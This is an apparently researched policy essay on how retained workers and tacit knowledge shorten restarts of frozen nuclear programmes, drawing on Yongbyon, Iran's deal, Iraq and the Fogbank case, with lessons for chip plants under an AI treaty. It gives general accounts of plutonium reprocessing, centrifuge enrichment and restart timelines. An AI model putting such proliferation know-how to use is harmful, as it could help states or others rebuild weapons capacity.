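# Retained staff and tacit know-how in restarting nuclear programmes, and what this means for chip plants under an AI agreement

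## What a nuclear restart needs

A nuclear restart is the return to operation of a reactor, enrichment plant or other nuclear facility that its owner had stopped. Restarts matter in arms control because governments sometimes agree to halt plants that can make material for bombs, and some of those agreements collapse. How soon the plants can run again depends on the condition of the buildings and machines, the stock of uranium or used fuel, and the operators, chemists, machinists, maintenance crews and supervising engineers. Some states keep these specialists employed, together and within reach while the plant is idle. On the face of it, they should be able to restart it sooner than newcomers who must first learn the work.

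North Korea and Iran both kept their nuclear specialists through long interruptions, and much of the public evidence on the value of doing so comes from them. Governments that wanted to limit advanced AI by treaty might stop or restrict chip plants, and they would then have to decide what the chip engineers should do in the meantime.

### Two routes to bomb material

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, divides making a nuclear weapon into three stages: producing the nuclear material, building a device around it, and fitting the device to an aircraft or missile. Both this study and Wood, Glaser and Kemp's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008) describe producing the material as the hardest stage. The material has to sustain an explosive chain reaction, which in practice means using either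 plutonium or uranium with a very high share of the isotope uranium-235.

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238, some of which absorbs neutrons in a running reactor and turns into plutonium-239. Operators unload the fuel and let it cool in a pool for several months. Chemists then dissolve it and separate the plutonium from the leftover uranium and radioactive waste, a step called reprocessing, before turning the plutonium into metal. North Korea does this at Yongbyon, in the north-west of the country. The reactor there, called the 5 MWe reactor after its nominal electrical output of five megawatts, burns natural uranium, so it doesn't need an enrichment plant. *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016) puts its best output at about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. The reactor still runs. Based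 on satellite images, 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) reports steady operation from January 2025 and a probable reprocessing campaign that summer.

The operators' work is less routine than a list of steps suggests. In the 1980s an uneven flow of neutrons overheated the lower part of the Yongbyon core, and fuel rods often failed. Engineers evened out the flow by leaving control rods partly inserted, and later by replacing some fuel rods with steel dummies, according to Braun and colleagues, who drew on talks with the site's director, Ri Hong Sop. In 2006 the operators were running the reactor at an output temperature of 300°C instead of 350°C, mainly to protect the metal cladding around ageing fuel. Reprocessing requires other skills. The first steps take place in hot cells, rooms with thick concrete walls, where technicians handle and repair equipment by remote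 control. Staff at a separate fuel plant convert uranium concentrate, cast the metal, machine the rods and clad them. A full core takes about 8,000 rods.

On the uranium route, chemists first turn uranium concentrate, or yellowcake, into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warm. The gas enters a centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so engineers link many of them into a cascade. Power reactors mostly need uranium with 2 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent. To make a bomb core, chemists must also convert the enriched gas into metal that can be shaped.

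Centrifuge programmes depend more on component makers. A centrifuge's rotor has to spin at great speed without wobbling, and *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, recounts that Iran lost a significant number of machines to imbalance before its engineers traced the fault to the technicians' work. The crew that runs the finished plant can be small. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, contrasts the 12,000 people at the wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium by an older method, with the handful of engineers and few dozen technicians who could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year. A team that small is cheap to keep on the payroll, but it is also easier to lose than a large one.

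Both routes need managers who can hold a large technical project together for years. Kemp, who studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that once the technology had become easy, the hard part was running a research and development programme. He cited Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own institutions. Headcounts are therefore a poor guide to the expertise a state has kept. Hwang (2016) estimates in *Current Status of Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* that North Korea trained around 8,000 scientists, engineers and technicians for Yongbyon, but counts only 200 to 300 of them as the core experts of the weapons programme.

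### What three agreements stopped

Under the Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and related plants within one month and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, monitor them, in return for heavy oil and two modern power reactors. The text, reproduced in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), postponed dismantlement until the new reactors were complete. The new reactors were never completed, so the old plant stayed in place, along with some 8,000 spent fuel rods that still contained their plutonium.

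After that deal broke down, North Korea negotiated with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea in the Six-Party Talks. The talks' *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007) set the end of that year as the deadline for disabling the 5 MWe reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel plant. North Korean workers removed equipment under US supervision but put it into storage, and they left the hot cells and plutonium laboratories untouched.

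The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, or JCPOA, limited Iran's nuclear programme but let it continue. Its *Annex I* allowed Iran to operate 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at its Natanz plant, enrich uranium up to 3.67 per cent and hold up to 300 kilograms of the product. Iran had to stop enrichment at the underground Fordow site, fill the core vessel of its unfinished Arak reactor with concrete, and forgo reprocessing for 15 years. Iran cut its uranium stockpile by 98 per cent, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but kept most of its centrifuges. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* lists about 10,000 basic and 1,000 more advanced centrifuges from Natanz in monitored storage at the same site.

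None of the three agreements required a government to break up its teams. The 1994 text has no clause on staff. In 2007 North Korea promised not to transfer know-how, but the people at Yongbyon could keep using it. The Iran deal let engineers continue testing advanced centrifuges on a small scale and allowed limited manufacture in later years.

### Freeze, disablement, dismantlement

A freeze stops a facility but leaves it intact, and its condition several years later depends on maintenance. During the freeze at Yongbyon, between 1994 and 2003, IAEA inspectors saw North Korean crews maintaining the reactor and the reprocessing plant. The crews did not maintain the fuel plant in the same way, since the country already had a large stock of fresh fuel. *Disabling DPRK Nuclear Facilities* (Albright and Brannan, 2007) reports that the parts of the fuel plant that handled corrosive chemicals fell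 into disrepair after about a year.

Disablement goes further. Workers remove or damage parts so that a restart takes months, but they don't demolish the facility. US officials developed the idea after North Korea's quick restart in 2003. American negotiators at first proposed some steps that were effectively permanent, while the North Koreans wanted temporary ones. By September 2007, Washington was asking for a delay of about a year. Albright and Brannan expected most of the options for the reactor, such as removing the gas blowers or the control-rod mechanisms, to delay a restart by no more than 6 to 12 months. Adding gadolinium oxide, a powder that absorbs neutrons, would have caused a longer delay. Once the powder had spread among the graphite blocks of the core, the operators would probably have had to replace the graphite in a highly radioactive space.

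Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, inspected the disablement work at Yongbyon in February 2008. His report, an appendix to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008), lists twelve disablement actions and gives the working definition of disablement as making a restart "more difficult, but not impossible". When he asked about civilian work for the staff there, officials told him it would have to wait until the facilities were dismantled.

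Albright and Brannan count a plant as dismantled once the damage is so great that rebuilding it would take about as long as building from scratch. The state can then no longer restart the plant and faces reconstitution, which means rebuilding a capability after losing the plant, the people or both. A single case can involve both restart and reconstitution. When North Korea brought Yongbyon back after 2002, the reactor needed a restart, but one section of the fuel plant had decayed so badly that the staff abandoned the building and set up makeshift equipment elsewhere on the site.

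### A simple model of restart time

Suppose a government has decided to restart. Its engineers must repair the plant, obtain the fuel or other material, and assemble trained people. If these three jobs go on side by side, the slowest sets the pace, and commissioning (testing the plant and bringing it up to full operation) comes afterwards:

restart time = the longest of (plant, material, people) + commissioning

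The time a restart takes is counted from the political decision to restart, and engineering does not determine when that decision comes. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, an assessment of the US and Israeli strikes of June 2025, treats rebuilding Iran's programme as ultimately a political choice. A government may also prepare before it announces its decision, for instance by secretly making spare control rods while inspectors watch the reactor. The restart will then look shorter to outsiders than the formula predicts.

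The numbers in the table below are invented. Commissioning takes 3 months in every row, and material takes 3 months unless the row gives another figure. Retained staff are ready at once, while new staff need 24 months of training.

| Invented case | Restart with staff kept | Restart with new staff | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs take 6 months | 9 | 27 | 18 |
| Repairs take 6 months, new fuel takes 12 | 15 | 27 | 12 |
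| Rebuilding takes 60 months | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| Rebuilding takes 60 months, or 48 with the old staff's help | 51 | 63 | 12 |
| Repairs take 6 months and must wait for trained staff | 9 | 33 | 24 |

If the plant is lightly damaged, keeping the staff saves 18 months, the difference between the repair time and the longer training time. A fuel shortage reduces that saving, because experienced staff have to wait for fuel too. If the plant needs 60 months of rebuilding, new staff can train during that time, so retained staff save time only by speeding up the rebuilding.

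The last row departs from the formula, and it may be the most realistic. At a nuclear site the same people often do the repairs, make the fuel and run the plant. If repairs cannot begin until new staff have learned, for example, which valve sticks and how to reach it with a remote manipulator, the training and repair times add up (24 + 6) instead of overlapping. Some overlap is likely in practice, which would put the saving between 18 and 24 months. Losing staff can also lengthen the repair, since an idle plant decays without maintenance. The three terms are therefore not independent, and a repair time in a real case may be short because staff stayed.

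Training time is the hardest of the restart model's numbers to estimate. CSIS says that it takes years to learn to build and operate centrifuges, and that people cannot learn uranium conversion from blueprints and manuals alone. Kemp argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. The two claims are compatible, because Kemp's is about whether a state can build one, while the model depends on how long it takes.

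Published estimates for real programmes show how much the state of the plant and material can change the restart time, even when the staff stay the same. Hecker told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that Yongbyon could restart in 6 to 12 months with about a quarter of the reactor's fuel unloaded. With the same workforce, he raised this to 12 to 18 months if North Korea finished the unloading and sold or disabled its fresh fuel. For Iran after the 2025 strikes, Iran Watch estimates less than a month to reach weapon-grade uranium if most of the material and some centrifuges are recoverable, and several years if little or nothing is. The shorter estimate starts only once the cascades are in place, so it leaves out most of the time needed to get the plant ready.

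Iraq is the clearest case of a country that kept its nuclear specialists after losing its facilities. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed wrecked those facilities, but the CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* reports both this figure and the agency's estimate that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for one bomb, even if sanctions and inspections ended. Buying material illicitly abroad could have cut that to under a year. Most of the five to seven years was therefore time to rebuild facilities and produce material, which Iraq would have needed even with thousands of specialists still in the country.

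## Tacit knowledge and how it is lost

People who stay with a stopped nuclear programme know things that its files do not contain. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), first published as an article in 1995. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that someone can put into words or symbols, so that others can store, copy and use it without meeting its author. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully put into words or symbols, and that perhaps nobody could. The chapter's example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone could explain, and which children learn by trying and failing.

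Some knowledge is unwritten only because nobody has recorded it, such as a pump setting that a technician knows but no manual gives. A government that expects a shutdown can have its staff record such things, as Iran decided to do with its weapons work in 2003. Other knowledge is difficult or impossible to write down. One American weapons designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that he had tried to write a classified textbook of his trade but could not, because "it's too dynamic."

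### Individuals, teams and organisations

Individual workers hold skills of hand, eye and judgement, which an organisation loses when they leave. For example, workers who bonded metal parts for the W84, a US cruise-missile warhead, first had to strip the oxide from each surface. Engineers tried several instruments for checking the result, but none worked as well as the human eye, which can see the surface turn shiny and then slightly hazy.

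A team holds knowledge that no single member has. More than twenty British scientists worked at the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War. Back in Britain, they helped write a manual from memory so that their country could build the same bomb. They could list its parts and explain its principle, but MacKenzie and Spinardi report that none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode, because other people had done that work. If a government breaks up a team, knowledge divided among its members becomes hard to use, even though they are all alive and as skilled as before.

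Some tacit knowledge lies in an organisation's routines for recruiting, training, buying parts, applying safety rules and deciding whose opinion counts. In the late 1980s, US warhead factories sent designers at the Livermore weapons laboratory 150 to 200 queries a month for each weapon system, asking whether a nicked or scratched part was still usable. This routine depended on factory staff who knew what to report and designers who knew what mattered. It could continue if any one of these people was replaced, but it would end if the factory closed.

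### The uninvention argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi used this account of skill to challenge the common belief that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Designing and making a nuclear weapon takes judgement and manual skill as well as written physics and engineering.
2. People acquire that judgement and skill by doing the work, beside others who already have them.
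3. Unused skill decays, and it dies out if its holders leave, retire or die before training successors.
4. A later team cannot copy a lost skill from documents, because the documents never contained all of it. The team has to create the skill again, which need not be easier than it was the first time.

After a long enough break in design and production, perhaps two generations, a state that wanted nuclear weapons would have to reinvent them. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which would not necessarily prevent rearmament but would slow it and might give other governments time to notice.

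The evidence on judgement comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the 1980s, American designers were using simulation programs of up to a million lines, but one designer said they explained at best 95 per cent of the physical phenomena, and sometimes only 50 per cent. Designers thought a prediction of explosive power "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent of the test result. They relied on judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust and which small changes to a weapon mattered. A newcomer with a background in the right physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Estimates of the number of experienced designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy.

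These laboratory staff had a motive to stress their own judgement, because a ban on nuclear testing threatened their work. But MacKenzie and Spinardi say that the minority of staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement. Neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology shows that later nuclear weapons programmes took longer than the American one, even though the states running them knew a bomb was possible and some had a description of one. If written knowledge were enough, they should have been much faster.

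| Programme | Began | First test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier programme existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A spy's description and diagram of the US bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known design to copy |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but no detailed bomb design |

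Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. His scientists had the American design but still had to repeat the calculations and experiments behind it. According to US officials, Pakistan received a proven design from China and took several years to master implosion, the technique of squeezing the bomb's core with shaped explosives.

These durations are weak evidence about skill, because every programme in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and some were short of money or staff. Livermore is a cleaner case, since it could draw on American stocks of bomb material and Los Alamos's written records. It opened in September 1952, and its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, both failed. But its designers had chosen an unfamiliar core material, uranium hydride, which explains part of the failure. MacKenzie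 and Spinardi also concede that the first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have worked, which counts against a strong version of their thesis. The history shows that documents did not make bomb-building quick, but not how many of the extra years were due to missing skill.

This evidence is also limited because none of these programmes was resuming work that its own people had once mastered. A state that has stopped its programme usually still has some former staff, who can at least say what the finished product should look like and which approaches failed.

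### Slower rather than impossible

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2013, Dennis accepts most of this history but concludes that a state without the relevant tacit knowledge can still succeed, though it will probably fail more often in the early stages, spend more and take longer. Dennis calls the lack of such knowledge a "show slower".

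He adds that a task can come to require less skill over time. His example is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and staff now need only learn to use the machine.

Iraq tried to make up for its lack of know-how by buying equipment. Before 1991, it acquired vacuum furnaces for casting uranium, a press suited to making explosive lenses, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software. After about fifteen years of work, it had at least five bomb designs but no final, practical one, and MacKenzie and Spinardi cite an assessment that its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people. The case doesn't isolate the effect of skill, because Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which pushed the programme towards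 uranium separation, generally a harder route than plutonium.

Published science lowers the barrier too, at least for design. In the Nth Country Experiment, recounted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons background to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a design, but did not have to cast the metal, mould the explosives or make the detonators fire together, the jobs that held up the Soviet and British teams. A state content with a crude weapon might avoid some of that work. Mackenzie and Spinardi say in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article on their research, that nothing they found rules out a fairly quick route to a crude device, and that South Africa took such short cuts to some extent.

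Tacit knowledge also seems to matter most at the start. Three of the four countries known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than the Americans had. Each already had a working team.

### Reactor operators and centrifuge makers

Weapon designers are an extreme case because they find out whether their judgement was right only when a bomb is tested, and tests are few and costly. Reactor operators can watch their instruments respond when they move a control rod, and a centrifuge maker can spin a rotor until it fails, look at the pieces and make another. People should be able to relearn these jobs sooner because the feedback is quick and cheap. Mistakes are harder to recover from in reprocessing, where an error in a hot cell can contaminate equipment that nobody can then approach.

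The uninvention argument also concerns longer gaps, in which a generation can retire without successors. The freeze at Yongbyon lasted less than nine years, and most of a workforce can still be of working age after that long. Over such a period, a state is more likely to lose skill because people change jobs or stop practising than because they die.

An intact plant also preserves some of the knowledge that went into it. Operators restarting a reactor do not have to work out again how to lay the pipes or where to put the instruments. Centrifuge makers benefit less, because even if their workshops survive, they must still make and balance every new rotor, which Iran struggled to do.

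The uninvention argument probably holds only in a weaker form for these trades. A state that lost its operators or component makers would need months or a few years to relearn their skills. Full reinvention would be likely only if the state had also lost the plant and records.

### Fogbank

The United States had this problem with a secret warhead material called Fogbank. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads, began a programme to extend the life of the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, which required new Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress, NNSA had kept few records of how workers made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The production buildings had closed in the 1990s, and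 only a small pilot plant remained. A Los Alamos journal article, quoted in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, explained that NNSA staff reconstructed the process from historical records.

NNSA knew the risk and planned a new plant at its Y-12 site in Tennessee, to open in March 2005, allowing two years for relearning the process there. It also considered an easier substitute material but rejected it, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Yet NNSA had warned, in its own review of an earlier warhead programme (cited by GAO), that past success in making something was often a poor guide to whether the agency could still make it.

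The plant opened about a year late. NNSA had meanwhile cut short its practice runs at the pilot plant to pay for other programmes. In March 2007, staff found faults in the final batches, and an urgent effort failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO puts the cost at $69 million: $22 million for solving the production problems, $23 million for developing the substitute after all, and $24 million for keeping the assembly plant in Texas on standby. That is about 2 per cent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the W76 programme to cost.

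Critics dispute how much of this to blame on lost skill. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning and management mattered at least as much as the lack of a trained workforce. GAO's dates partly support this, since the plant opened a year late and the warhead was delayed by almost exactly the same amount.

But the two explanations are connected. Although the plant opened late, about eighteen months remained before the first warhead was due. That might well have been enough for an experienced crew, but not for one that had to relearn the process. Some of the mismanagement also reflected skills the organisation had lost. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing plant for 30 years, and GAO found that this lack of recent experience made trouble more likely. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff, and argued with NNSA over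 which safety rules applied.

The staff did relearn the process. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that NNSA said it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. That was about two years after the plant's late opening, roughly as long as NNSA had allowed. The relearning could not properly begin until the plant was running, so the training time was added to the construction time instead of overlapping with it.

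### What slows the loss

Continued practice protects skill best, and keeping people on the payroll does not guarantee that they stay skilled. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes how the United States planned to be able to resume explosive nuclear testing after stopping in 1992. A 1993 presidential directive required the laboratories to be ready to test within 24 to 36 months of an order. They kept staff and ran exercises at the Nevada test site, which had a list of retired testers it could call on. Yet a former associate director of Los Alamos said that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed", and in 2021 analysts at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline. The test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded, and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse.

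Ritchie ranks disarmament by how hard it would be to reverse. He borrows a distinction between weak decline, in which a state stops using a technology but keeps the people, equipment and institutions behind it, and strong decline, in which it loses them. A frozen plant with a retained workforce is in weak decline. The American testing programme was also supposed to stay in weak decline, but it drifted towards strong decline despite the plans and the money. Ritchie therefore doubts that a disarmed state could keep a weapons complex ready for rapid use over the long term.

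A laboratory can also replace some of the knowledge it loses. Ritchie discusses work by Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and Christopher Henke, who hold that an organisation must constantly repair and revise its knowledge, whether or not it has stopped an activity. After 1992, the US laboratories rebuilt much of their work around simulation and new experimental facilities. On this view, a laboratory can remain competent after the last people to have carried out a nuclear test retire, provided their successors have found other ways to check their judgement.

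An earlier pause in testing shows how those checks can fail. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years from 1958. Veterans told MacKenzie and Spinardi that staff came to trust their computer programs more during those years, especially once some senior people had left. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. Without test results to check their judgement against, the staff had not noticed it getting worse.

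Generations of staff need to overlap because training takes so long. If a designer needs five to ten years beside experienced colleagues, a laboratory that stops recruiting for a decade may lose those colleagues to retirement just as the next intake arrives. In the 1990s, the American laboratories had trouble attracting and keeping people for senior posts, and Congress set up a commission on the problem in 1996. Ritchie adds that nuclear work had by then become a poor career move in the US armed forces, which shows that staff can leave without being dismissed.

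Records help most when readers already have related skills and can fill in what the records leave out. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made most of the plutonium cores in the US stockpile between 1952 and 1989, left far more records than the Fogbank line did. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of reports, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and drawings in a vault in Denver. A welding procedure can give a new welder the right settings without a long search, but the welder must still learn to make a sound joint.

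Neighbouring civilian work keeps related skills in use. MacKenzie and Spinardi point to nuclear power, whose staff handle and machine nuclear materials and predict the behaviour of neutrons. They also point to the shaping of explosive blasts, which is used in mining and in making diamonds. Dennis makes a similar point about the first bomb, noting that many American physicists of the 1930s had learned to solder and to trace electrical faults as radio amateurs. Such work preserves general ability better than it preserves knowledge of a particular plant. An engineer from a modern power station would understand a control rod but would not know how the Yongbyon core in particular behaves.

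The nuclear cases give only rough dates for how fast skill fades, unlike the production data used in studies of chip manufacture. American designers became overconfident after three years without tests. Ten to twenty years after Fogbank production ended, almost nobody at NNSA could still make it. A veteran thought, 24 years after the last American test, that his successors would have to reinvent the whole process. The shorter break is probably only part of why Fogbank was easier to recover than testing would be. Its makers had to relearn only one material, while a US Air Force analyst cited by Ritchie lists 15 specialities for an underground nuclear test, from drilling to nuclear chemistry, and the people in them have to work together.

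## North Korea's reactor and reprocessing staff through two shutdowns

The staff of the reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon had a shorter break than the makers of Fogbank, and at least some of them stayed with their equipment during it. North Korea stopped the 5 MWe reactor in 1994 and restarted it in early 2003. It stopped the reactor again in July 2007, and satellite images next showed signs of operation in August 2013.

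### Who stayed during the freeze

There is no public staff list for Yongbyon from the freeze years, and no count of the people who left. Most of what outsiders know comes from what the site's managers told American visitors after the first restart. Braun and colleagues report that Ri Hong Sop, the site's director, told a Stanford University delegation in 2004 that his staff had continued to maintain the reactor.

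The staff also worked with an American team to seal the stopped reactor's 8,000 used fuel rods in 400 steel canisters, because the rods had begun to corrode in their pool. According to Hecker's (2004) testimony to the US Senate, *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*, preparations began in 1995 and the job lasted until June 2000. The work gave the staff some practice in moving irradiated rods safely, but none in dissolving them.

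They apparently did not move to the civilian reactors the United States had promised under the Agreed Framework. Ri said none of his people had worked on that project.

The one clue about the younger engineers comes from 2010, when Hecker learned that the designers of a new reactor at Yongbyon were in their forties and had spent their whole careers at the site. They must have been on the staff during the freeze, when they were in their twenties or thirties. It is not known how many of their colleagues left or whether anyone trained new operators on the stopped equipment.

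### The restart of 2003

Kim Gye Gwan, a North Korean vice foreign minister, told Hecker's delegation that his government gave up on the Agreed Framework because of American actions in November 2002. The government expelled the inspectors in December. Braun and colleagues date the reactor's restart to January 2003, while the staff told Hecker it was February. Either way, the restart came within about three months of the political decision and surprised many analysts.

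Maintenance crews had kept the reactor ready, and the site still had a load of fresh fuel rods made before the freeze. The operators did not fully trust the metal cladding on fuel that old, so they unloaded the rods in March 2005, after two years instead of the usual three. The rods had held up well.

The reprocessing plant's staff claimed to have dissolved all 8,000 rods in a single campaign from mid-January to the end of June 2003. They said they had worked around the clock in four six-hour shifts and processed 375 kilograms of uranium a day. The rods held about 50 tonnes of uranium, which would take 133 days to process at that rate. The claimed campaign lasted about 165 days, so the claim is at least arithmetically possible. The staff also said they had spent three months installing extra glove boxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves) to turn the plutonium into metal.

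These chemists had little practice before the freeze, if North Korea's account is true. The government admitted to only one run with radioactive fuel, in 1990, when the plant processed about 80 irradiated rods and yielded some 60 grams of plutonium. Outside experts dispute how much more the plant had separated before inspections began in 1992. Either the staff had more experience than their government admitted, or a crew that had done the job once, on a small scale, could do it at full scale thirteen years later. In the second case, the staff's familiarity with the building and its equipment may have mattered more than long practice at running the plant.

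The evidence of retained skill is better at the reactor. The chief engineer told the Stanford visitors that his staff had taken the fuel-rod failures of the 1980s into account when they restarted, and in the first year only one rod's cladding ruptured. But a new crew might have learned some of the same lessons from the operating records. In 2008, North Korea gave the United States copies of more than 18,000 pages of these records, covering the reactor and the reprocessing plant.

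The plant and fuel were ready within weeks, so training a new crew would probably have been the slowest part of the restart. Keeping the staff should therefore have saved the most time in a case like this. How much time it saved is unknown, because Yongbyon has never restarted without its experienced staff.

### What Hecker saw in January 2004

Hecker spent just under seven hours at Yongbyon on 8 January 2004. The control-room displays showed the reactor at full thermal power, and steam was rising from the cooling tower. At the fuel pool, many of the American canisters were missing or open. Hecker picked a closed one at random, and when the staff opened it under water, it was empty.

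The reprocessing plant was idle, and the visitors saw the hot cells only through shielded windows. In a conference room, the staff handed Hecker a glass jar that they said held 200 grams of plutonium metal from the 2003 campaign. The jar was heavy, slightly warm and radioactive, which fitted their claim but did not prove it. Hecker pointed out that even a positive test for plutonium would not show when they had separated it. Ri replied, correctly, that dating the separation would require measuring the ratio of americium to plutonium-241.

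Hecker concluded that the staff had the facility, equipment and expertise to reprocess fuel on the scale they claimed. They had answered all his chemistry questions "very competently". He could not confirm that the plant had run in 2003, and he met nobody who convinced him that North Korea could turn plutonium metal into a bomb.

His judgement of the staff rests mostly on conversations with the director and two chief engineers, who were probably among the most knowledgeable people on the site. He did not watch any reprocessing, but later events support his judgement. The staff ran a second campaign in the second half of 2005, which Braun and colleagues estimate yielded 10 to 14 kilograms of plutonium, and in October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear device. By August 2005 the chemists had also installed vertical columns in place of some of the tanks in which they separated uranium and plutonium.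 This raised the plant's daily capacity by about 30 per cent and left less plutonium in the waste. A crew that knew only its old instructions would have struggled to make such a change.

### The second shutdown

The staff had less freedom to maintain their equipment after July 2007. Yongbyon officials told Hecker in February 2008 that they could do no maintenance because the IAEA had sealed the facilities, and that they would lose the ability to restart if this lasted long, though they did not say how long. So the second agreement left the workforce in place but stopped the maintenance that had helped make the first restart quick.

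The workers still had plenty to do. They removed machinery from the fuel plant and the front end of the reprocessing plant, cut the reactor's outer cooling pipes, stripped its cooling tower and began unloading its fuel. Hinge Points' *2008*, an online photographic record of Hecker's visit, shows motors, tanks and lathes wrapped in plastic and stored on the site. If the agreement failed, the workers who had removed the equipment would be there to reinstall it.

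In a report published by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, Hecker estimated that North Korea would need 6 to 18 months to regain its earlier output of about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year. Most of that time was for preparing fuel. The site had less than a quarter of a load of finished rods and enough bare rods for another load, but the bare rods were meant for a larger reactor, and machining and cladding them would take close to a year. If North Korea agreed to bend the bare rods, recasting them would add several months. If it sold them, making new ones would add about a year. Hecker allowed no time for training operators, evidently because he expected the existing crew to do the work.

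North Korea suspended the disablement in September or October 2008 and began to reverse it, according to Hecker's briefing slides, *Report from North Korea* (2009). It expelled the inspectors and the American technicians on 14 April 2009 and restarted the reprocessing plant on 29 April, about seven months after the first reversals. Hecker had expected that undoing the disablement at this plant would take "a matter of months". On 3 November, state media announced that the staff had finished reprocessing the fuel.

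The reactor took far longer to restart than he had estimated. North Korea announced in April 2009 that it would restore normal operations at Yongbyon, but the first signs that the reactor was running came 52 months after the inspectors left.

Some of this delay may have had a technical cause. In June 2008, four months after Hecker made his estimate, North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower as a goodwill gesture. Braun and colleagues suggest that the reactor then had no adequate cooling until 2013, when workers finished a pump house on the river for the new reactor beside it.

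But political choice probably accounts for most of the 52 months. A government that urgently wanted plutonium could probably have found another way to cool the reactor well before 2013, and Hecker had thought the inside of the old tower could be rebuilt in less than a year. In November 2010, a vice minister told Hecker's delegation that Yongbyon would switch to uranium enrichment and a light-water reactor, the type used in most of the world's nuclear power stations. The 5 MWe reactor's former chief engineer said that reactor was on standby. When Hecker told him that many in the West thought it would never run again, he answered, "that's what they said in 2003".

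North Korea announced in April 2013 that it would restart the reactor, and the reactor was running by August. Work on the pump house and perhaps the fuel was under way before the announcement, so these four months are not a fair measure of the restart time either. They neither confirm nor refute Hecker's estimate of 6 to 18 months. Hecker was also estimating when full output would return, which took longer still. The reactor ran intermittently and at low power after 2013, and in late 2015 Braun and colleagues estimated that its fuel contained less than 6 kilograms of plutonium. Ageing equipment, a shortage of river water or a loss of operating skill could each explain this, and no published evidence distinguishes between them.

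### The unfinished 50 MW reactor

In 1994, North Korea was also building a reactor at Yongbyon with ten times the electrical output of the small one. It could have produced about 55 kilograms of plutonium a year. The staff told Hecker they had been within a year of finishing it when the freeze began, but Lewis, Pollack and Schmerler think it was still several years from completion (*North Korea Resuming Construction at the Yongbyon 50 MW(e) Reactor*, 2022).

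Nobody maintained the site during the freeze. In January 2004 Hecker saw cracked concrete and heavily corroded steel, and Ri told him he was dismayed by its condition. In 2005 Ri was more hopeful. A design study had found that building could continue with much of the original equipment, and he said his workers were ready to start. A year later they had done little except remove rust. Ri said the main obstacle was the factories outside Yongbyon that had to supply the parts. North Korea could not easily import them, and Ri was still waiting for instructions on the schedule. By February 2008, Hecker considered the reactor beyond saving.

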